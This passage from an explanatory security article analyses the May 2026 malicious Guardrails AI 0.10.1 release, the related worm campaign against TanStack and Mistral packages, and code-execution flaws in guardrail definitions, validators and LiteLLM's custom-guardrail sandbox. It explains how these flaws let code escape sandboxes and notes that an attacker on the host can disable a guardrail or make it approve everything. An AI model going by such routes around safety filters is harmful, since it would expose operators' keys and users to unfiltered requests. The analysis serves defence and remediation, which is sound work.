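The company also announced that at 2 p.m. on 13 May, 44 hours after the malicious release, it would cancel every API key for Guardrails Hub (its collection of validators) and Snowglobe (another of its products). It couldn't cancel its users' other keys. The advisory told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential the machine could reach, and look for unfamiliar repositories and automated jobs in their GitHub accounts.

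The advisory describes those affected as users who installed 0.10.1 on 11 May, but 6 p.m. Pacific time that day was already 1 a.m. on 12 May in UTC, which many servers use in their logs. A company that searched such logs for installations on 11 May would have found none, even if it had installed the malware.

Automatic warnings also arrived weeks apart. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared less than five hours after the release. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received the CVE record more than three weeks later, on 5 June, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*. A company whose tools checked only for CVE numbers in NVD would have learned of the malware long after the malware could have copied its keys. By then the project had released a clean version, 0.10.2.

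### The worm that reached Guardrails AI

OSV attributes the malicious release to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks, and to a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. The worm uses the credentials it steals to infect other packages, like the npm worm that followed the Trivy attack. The security company Socket dates the campaign to 29 April and suspects TeamPCP, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

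TanStack, a set of free tools for building websites, was one of the main victims. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). LiteLLM reports that they also hit 65 packages from the automation company UiPath, and that the attack affected more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI in total. SafeDep's *mistralai* gives a figure of over 400 for npm, but that figure counts malicious versions, and one package can have several.

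The other PyPI victim was Mistral AI's library for calling its models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces that compromise to TanStack and says a developer's device was involved. The malicious library appeared on PyPI at most about an hour before Guardrails AI 0.10.1. The attacker may have got the token from the Guardrails AI employee in a similar way, but Gurucul's account doesn't explain how. The attack also affected OpenAI, which lost a limited number of credentials from code repositories that two of its employees could access, according to The Hacker News (2026).

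The malicious Mistral library did not affect LiteLLM, because LiteLLM's gateway sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs the library. This is an advantage of having fewer dependencies, though LiteLLM's developers have to maintain the code that sends those requests.

Guardrails AI did not use Trusted Publishing, PyPI's system of temporary credentials, to release version 0.9.1. If the same was true in May, the attacker could have stolen a permanent publishing credential. Temporary credentials might not have prevented the attack, because the TanStack attackers took a token from the project's pipeline while it was running.

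Socket recommended that developers who had installed any of the malicious packages replace their npm publishing tokens first, then GitHub credentials, then cloud keys. That order makes sense against a worm, which can use a stolen publishing token to infect everyone who installs the owner's packages, while a stolen cloud key mostly harms its owner.

### What happened on users' machines

Guardrails AI said it had seen no requests to its infrastructure from version 0.10.1 and no evidence in its logs of anyone taking user data through its systems. This is reassuring about the company's own servers, but it is weak evidence about the machines of people who installed the package. The malware fetched its second program from a server that didn't belong to Guardrails AI, and it could send stolen keys to the attackers without going through the company.

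The lack of requests suggests that few people used 0.10.1 for long. Some validators ran their models on the company's servers, so an application that used one would have contacted those servers. But an application that ran all its checks locally, or an automated test that loaded the package once, might not have contacted them, even though loading the package was enough to run the malware.

The advisory doesn't include a download count. At the usual rate, people would have downloaded Guardrails AI about 650 times in two hours. During the March attack on LiteLLM, people downloaded the malicious versions at about 40–50% of the package's usual rate. If Guardrails AI's users behaved similarly, they downloaded version 0.10.1 about 250 to 340 times. This is a rough guess because it ignores the time of day, and it counts downloads rather than victims.

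### Settings and add-ons that run code

In May the attacker had to break into the company's publishing system. Some flaws in guardrail software let an attacker run code without such a break-in, because the software accepts programs as part of its settings or add-ons. The table lists two such flaws in Guardrails AI and one in LiteLLM. Severity scores go from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | What could run an attacker's code | Severity | Affected versions | Repair |
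|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-45858 (Guardrails AI) | Loading a crafted file that defines a guard | 7.8 or 8.8 | 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-31233 (Guardrails AI) | Installing a malicious validator | 9.8 | Up to 0.6.7 | No fixed version named; installer since retired |
| CVE-2026-59821 (LiteLLM) | Saving a custom guardrail | 2.1, 4.7 or 7.2 | Before 1.82.0 | Fixed in 1.82.0 |

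**CVE-2024-45858** was a flaw that could make Guardrails AI run part of a file defining a guard as Python code. The security company HiddenLayer first contacted the project about it on 8 July 2024, and the fix came out ten weeks later, according to the company's *Guardrails Vulnerability Report* (2024). OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) rates its severity 7.8, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026) rates it 8.8. The ratings differ only in whether they treat the attack as local or as coming over a network. Both are defensible, because the victim opens the file locally but may well have downloaded it from a stranger.

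According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), when a user installed a validator from Guardrails Hub, the framework ran a script chosen by the validator's publisher without checking it properly. Anyone who could publish a malicious validator could run code on the computers of people who installed it. NVD published this record on 12 May, the day of the quarantine, but the attacker behind 0.10.1 used stolen publishing secrets and didn't need the flaw.

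The 9.8 rating in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) seems a little high. It is based on the victim not having to do anything, but according to the same record, somebody has to install the malicious validator. Counting that step would lower the score to 8.8.

The record doesn't name a fixed version, so users can't tell from it whether a release after 0.6.7 is safe. Guardrails AI has since turned the validators into ordinary PyPI packages and set 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for the Hub's private registry, according to its migration guide, *Migrating to 0.11.0*. The guide doesn't mention the flaw, but without the registry, the old installer should have nothing to fetch.

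**CVE-2026-59821** is the flaw in LiteLLM's custom guardrails that Wiz exploited in its research. LiteLLM restricted what a custom guardrail's Python code could do during a test, but not after an administrator saved the guardrail for real use, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026). As of 9 July 2026, CISA had recorded no attacks using the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59821*.

LiteLLM's maintainers rated the flaw 2.1, GitLab rated it 4.7, and Red Hat, which sells business software, rated it 7.2. GitLab and Red Hat both assigned 1.2 points for how hard the attack is, but GitLab assigned 3.4 for the damage and Red Hat assigned 5.9. (The scoring system rounds the total up.) Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* argues that the flaw gives an attacker full control of the gateway process, including its secrets. Red Hat's rating seems more realistic, given how much an attacker could access with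 a gateway's keys.

There is still a case for a low rating, because the attacker normally has to be an administrator already. If one engineer runs the gateway and writes its guardrails, the flaw gives that engineer little new power. But if a compliance team writes the guardrails, the flaw could give the team access to keys it was never supposed to see. The flaw is also much more dangerous on a gateway without a master key, where LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator. With Red Hat's assessment of the damage, the flaw would score 9.8 on such a gateway.

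LiteLLM fixed the flaw by applying the restrictions from testing to saved guardrails too. However, those restrictions had their own flaw, which let code escape the sandbox, so operators who stopped at version 1.82.0 were still vulnerable. LiteLLM fixed this second flaw in version 1.83.10, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026).

Version 1.82.0 came out before the malicious 1.82.7 in March, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) dates the flaw's public record to 8 July. Operators who had pinned an older version to avoid malicious releases could have kept the flaw for months without a warning.

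### Why guardrails accept code, and how to limit it

Operators want to block different things, and a framework's makers can't write every check in advance. Guardrails AI moved its validators out of the core package in version 0.4 so that developers could install only the ones they needed. A smaller core package also leaves less code for an attacker to exploit, but the change required a way to fetch and run add-ons. CVE-2026-31233 was a vulnerability in that mechanism.

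People are also less suspicious of settings than of programs. HiddenLayer imagined a user loading a guard definition (a list of safety rules) that somebody had recommended on a forum. Many people who would never run a stranger's program might do this, especially if they didn't know that a guard definition could contain one.

The simplest fix for many checks is to define them in a format that can hold only data. A list of banned words, a maximum length or a threshold doesn't need its own code. CodeAnt AI's *Code Injection (CWE-94) in LiteLLM Guardrail Engine* recommends this where possible, although such a format limits what operators can check.

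Some checks do need custom code, for example to compare an answer with a company's own database. CodeAnt AI recommends applying the same sandbox in testing and production, limiting the gateway's access to secrets, and requiring approval for changes to guardrails. LiteLLM ran the test code inside the gateway's own process, so code that escaped the sandbox had immediate access to the gateway. Running the code on a separate machine without keys would leave an escaped attacker much less to steal. Such a machine also suits guard models.

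Add-ons are harder to restrict because a validator that runs an AI model has to be a program. Moving the validators to PyPI lets users pin their exact contents and lets PyPI quarantine a bad one. But a validator from PyPI can still use whatever access the application has, and Guardrails AI 0.10.1 was itself an ordinary PyPI package.

None of these repairs would have kept the malicious code out of 0.10.1, because the code was in the framework itself. Restricting the application's outgoing connections could have stopped it from doing much, since it had to fetch its second program from an outside server. An application that only needs to contact one AI provider can often work with the rest of the internet blocked.

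### A missing guardrail and a compromised machine

The May incident could have left an operator with no guardrail, or with a working guardrail on a compromised machine. During the quarantine, automated builds that downloaded Guardrails AI from PyPI would have failed, even if they had pinned a clean version. A developer in a hurry might have removed the framework to get the application running again. For someone who had installed the malicious version, 0.10.1, a few hours earlier, all the checks would have kept running without error messages.

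When the shared filter in the earlier example stopped responding for two hours, failing open let an average of 1.4 more harmful requests reach each service's model, which might have refused them anyway. On a compromised machine, the guardrail still blocks harmful requests, but malware that runs once can copy every key the application can read.

The missing guardrail is also easier to notice, because regular test prompts will expose it. The same prompts would have revealed nothing wrong on a machine with 0.10.1, where the validators still worked. The operator would have had to check outgoing connections, installed versions or changes to their GitHub account to find the malware.

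Recovery is also very different. Restoring a missing guardrail protects later requests, although it can't undo harm from earlier ones. Downgrading from 0.10.1 to 0.10.0 removes the malicious lines but not necessarily the malware they started, which, according to OSV, tries to stay on the machine. The operator may have to rebuild the machine and replace all its keys, and can't take back data the attacker has already copied.

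For most chatbots, a compromised machine is clearly worse than a harmful request that gets past the guardrail. This is less obvious for an agent that can move money, because one such request could be very expensive if no other check stops it. But an attacker who controls the application's machine may also be able to disable the guardrail or make it approve everything.
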